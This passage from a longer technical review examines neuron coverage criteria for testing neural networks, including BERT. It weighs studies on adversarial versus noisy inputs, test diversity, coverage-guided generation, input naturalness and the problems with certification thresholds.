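Boundary and strong activation coverage rose in all three of these series. They may have risen because the network made mistakes or only because the inputs were unusual. Both measures count neuron outputs outside the range seen in training, and any unusual image can produce those, whether or not the network labels it correctly. Separating the two explanations requires a control group of inputs that are just as unusual but labelled correctly.

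Ren and colleagues included one in their study of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They gave the models tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. For each task, they picked 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. The noisy version had a small change that didn't affect the model's answer, such as "Htow" for "How". The adversarial version had a change that an attack tool chose to make the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". They then added either the 5,000 noisy texts or the 5,000 adversarial texts to the originals.

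Adding adversarial texts raised the boundary coverage of BERT, a 2018 model that reads and classifies text, from 49.6% to about 70%. But noisy texts, the control group, had nearly the same effect. The table gives the average increases in percentage points, with noisy texts first and adversarial texts second.

| Criterion | Models that read text | Models that write text | Models that do both |
|---|---|---|---|
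| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary | 19.3 / 19.8 | 21.6 / 22.1 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong activation | 19.4 / 20.1 | 21.8 / 22.6 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causal | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

Ren and colleagues put the average coverage advantage of adversarial texts at 0.32%. They give 0.28% elsewhere in the results, and the 33 pairs of values in their full table average 0.23 percentage points. All three figures are far smaller than the 4.6 points that noisy texts added on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that coverage rises mainly because the inputs are new, not because the answers are wrong.

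A small difference can still be real, and the advantage of the adversarial texts was statistically significant at the 5% level in 16 of the 33 cases. Chance alone would produce only one or two such results. For neuron coverage in models that write text, adversarial texts produced more than twice the increase that noisy texts did. But Ren and colleagues overstate the evidence in one case by treating the result for boundary coverage in the models that do both as nearly significant (p = 0.064), although the noisy texts had raised the score more.

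Adding adversarial texts to the originals lowered NLC, the measure based on covariances, as Kim and colleagues had warned it could. Slightly altered copies of existing texts often produce outputs close to the average and so reduce the variance.

Averaging may have hidden part of the difference between noisy and adversarial texts. A transformer computes an output for every word or part of a word, and Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's outputs over the whole text. If a neuron outputs 1 on one misspelt word in a twenty-word text and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.05, well below every threshold they used. Using each neuron's highest output instead might separate the two kinds of text better. They tested neither SS nor t-way coverage, so their results don't show whether measuring combinations of neurons would also help.

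### Coverage and variety

The claim about diversity has much better support. Ren and colleagues compared three test suites for each task: 5,000 original texts, 5,000 noisy copies of a small subset of those texts, and a larger set of noisy copies of the same subset. If coverage reflects diversity, the original texts should score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. For classification tasks, they report this order in 26 of 33 cases. The correct count is 25, because the version of NLC that ignores any test that would lower the score gave 0.479 for the originals and 0.481 for the larger set of copies. If coverage were unrelated to diversity, each of the six possible orders would be equally likely, and the expected order would occur in about five or six cases.

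They also tested text generation, and report 44 successes in 56 cases overall, though their tables contain 55 cases. Most of the failures involved NLC, or neuron coverage with a threshold so low that almost every neuron was already on.

In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues varied the number of classes, comparing 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts divided equally between two classes. For BERT, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was 59.0%, 67.5% and 83.0%, respectively. Doubling the suite added 8.5 points, and replacing half of the texts with texts from another class added 15.5 more. Coverage followed the expected order in 30 of 33 cases.

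This result favours the single-neuron criteria, but the two experiments are probably not independent. In 29 of the 33 cases, the score for the suite with two classes matches the score for the original texts in the first experiment to three decimal places, which suggests that Ren and colleagues used the same data twice.

Usman and colleagues obtained a similar result for images. Of the 14 scores they calculated, 11 were highest for the suite with all ten digits. The network's accuracy was between 95% and 98% on every suite and did not reflect the difference. SS coverage, which Sun and colleagues had designed to capture interactions, was one of the three exceptions, and in these tests it was a poorer guide to variety than several measures of single neurons. The use of feature maps may again explain this.

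A tester can find the same problems more easily without coverage. Counting the labels shows whether a suite contains only one class, and a simple comparison of the texts shows whether most are near-copies of a few. Coverage would be more valuable if it could detect gaps that aren't visible in the inputs or labels, such as a missing style of handwriting, but none of these experiments tested whether it can.

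The relation also does not hold for tests that a tool has generated to raise coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. If p(c) is the share of images that the network assigns to class c, and C is the number of classes, the measure is

evenness = −(sum over c of p(c) · log p(c)) / log C.

Evenness is 1 if all classes are equally frequent and 0 if every image gets the same label. With ten classes, a suite divided equally between two of them scores 0.30. Only 3 of 64 correlations between neuron coverage and evenness were strong and positive, and 21 were negative. A varied suite usually has high coverage, but some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for higher coverage tends to push images towards those classes and can make the suite less varied.

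### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

Tools that generate tests often find many failures, but this may be due to the search method rather than the coverage target. In the experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, the attacks succeeded on 65% of images without any coverage target. Measuring what coverage contributes requires running the same tool with and without the target. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, 36 studies reported how many error-revealing inputs a tool had generated, but only 8 examined the effect of coverage guidance. Nine examined how varied the errors were.

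Ren and colleagues made such a comparison. They first generated 10,000 new texts from 1,000 originals by random changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym or changing the tense of a verb. They then repeated the process with coverage as a guide, keeping altered texts that raised coverage without changing the model's answer and altering them again later.

| Guide | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Difference from random |
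|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | +15 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | +212 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | +226 |
| All three | 2,045 | +456 |

The 4.56% in the paper's abstract comes from the last row and is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the tool found 29% more adversarial texts. The paper's introduction gives 3.35% instead, which does not match these results.

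Neuron coverage alone made no measurable difference. Its gain of 15 texts is well within the difference of about 50 that would typically separate two runs of random changes. The other gains are too large to be due to chance, even allowing for the fact that many of the texts were derived from the same originals.

But these results may be due to repeated alteration rather than coverage. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the random version altered only the original texts, whereas the guided version also altered texts that it had already altered. Several rounds of changes take a text further from the original, so the network is more likely to give a different answer, and that answer is sometimes correct. Repeated alteration would also explain the ranking. Neuron coverage soon nears its maximum, so few texts raise it and the tool seldom reuses any. With three criteria, a text qualifies if it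 raises any of them, so the tool reuses more. A fair comparison would let the random version reuse the same number of texts, chosen at random.

The run with all three criteria took 265 seconds, but the paper gives no time for the random version. At its failure rate of 15.9%, random generation would need about 2,900 more texts to find another 456 failures. If a computer can produce and check those texts faster than it can calculate coverage, random generation is the better choice for a tester who only wants failures. On the text-generation task, guidance by all three criteria took 7,702 seconds and lowered the quality of the model's output by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random changes.

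The small gain in this experiment is compatible with the loss that Harel-Canada and colleagues found, because the two tools used coverage differently. Ren and colleagues used it to choose which texts to develop further, so it did not interfere with the changes themselves. Harel-Canada and colleagues included it in the calculation that altered each image, where it competed with the attack. Pei and colleagues had done the same in DeepXplore, and they also found fewer disagreements between networks when they included the coverage term.

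### Inputs that nobody would submit

A failure matters less if the input that causes it will never occur in use. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore checked whether images stayed natural as coverage rose. They used two standard scores for artificial images. One compares the features that an image-recognition network finds in the altered and original images. The other is higher when such a network can assign each image clearly to one class and the set of images spans many classes. Neither score suits handwritten digits, so they applied them only to the photographs and driving scenes.

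Only 1 of the 64 results showed a strong link between higher coverage and more natural images, and in 44, higher coverage went with less natural images. The easiest way to activate an inactive neuron is often to use an unusual input. Sun and colleagues likewise got images far from the originals when they forced neurons above their highest training outputs.

Unnatural inputs can make a coverage criterion look more effective than it is, because networks often fail on strange images and strange images also raise coverage. They can also lead a tester to pursue coverage items that only meaningless inputs could exercise. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call neuron coverage useless on these grounds, but they warn against making it the goal of test generation, since a tool may then produce less realistic and less varied inputs to get a higher score.

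### What an uncovered item still shows

Defenders of coverage can answer that it was meant to show what the tests have left out, not to predict the number of failures. Kim and colleagues made this point in their review of NLC, where they distinguished finding faults from covering behaviour.

The argument has a firm basis in how a ReLU network works. If a neuron outputs 0 in every test, changing the weights from it to the next layer would not change any test result. In the small network, the input (0, 1) switches off the second neuron of the second layer. A suite that contained only this input could not reveal a mistake, however large, in the weights from that neuron to the output. No correlation study can overturn this argument, because it concerns what a suite cannot detect rather than how many failures the suite contains.

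In ordinary programs, a test cannot expose a faulty statement without running it. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that code coverage is still widely used, although research on ordinary software has also found that it may not correlate with defect detection.

This reply justifies less than it may seem to. For single neurons at a threshold of 0, it requires only that each neuron be on at least once, which a handful of tests often achieves. For pairs and larger groups, it requires much more, but most of the additional combinations may be harmless or infeasible. Usman and colleagues use their tool to display a network in which one neuron never switches on. They say that either the network doesn't need the neuron and the developer can remove it, or the test suite has a gap, so somebody has to investigate which explanation is right.

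A list of uncovered items is therefore more useful than the percentage. The counts that Usman and colleagues' tool keeps for each item also help, since a neuron that was on in one test out of a thousand has hardly been tested. Ren and colleagues also suggest using coverage to choose which texts people should label when there is money for only a few. This use relies on coverage's link with diversity, which has better evidence behind it than the link with mistakes, but they did not test it.

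### The problem with a required score

Regulators might want a minimum score, as aviation authorities do for code. Usman and colleagues expected criteria based on a network's structure to be likely candidates for certifying safety-critical systems, because they resemble the measures that engineers already use. A minimum score would need to mean roughly the same thing for different networks, though, and the measurements by Li and colleagues suggest that it does not. They ran the standard test images through networks of different depths and calculated neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75:

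| Type of network | Test images | Layers | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 5, 6, 7 | 23.8%, 59.4%, 67.1% |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 11, 13, 16, 19 | 48.2%, 46.7%, 45.8%, 41.5% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 21, 37, 54 | 75.4%, 71.8%, 58.9% |

The score rises with depth in the LeNets and falls in the other two types, although the images are the same within each type. If the required score were 60%, the same CIFAR-10 images would be enough for the 37-layer ResNet but not for the 54-layer one. A developer could therefore pass by switching networks, without adding any tests. This also makes it risky to follow Usman and colleagues' suggestion that developers prefer the model with higher coverage.

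In aviation, the required MC/DC score is 100%, and engineers can examine each condition the tests have not covered. Neural networks have too many uncovered items to examine individually, and nobody has shown that a lower score, such as 60% or 90%, is enough to make a test suite adequate. Guo and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate the criteria, and call for common guidelines on experiments and test data. Until such guidelines exist, a certifying body would have little basis for choosing one criterion over another, let alone setting a minimum score.
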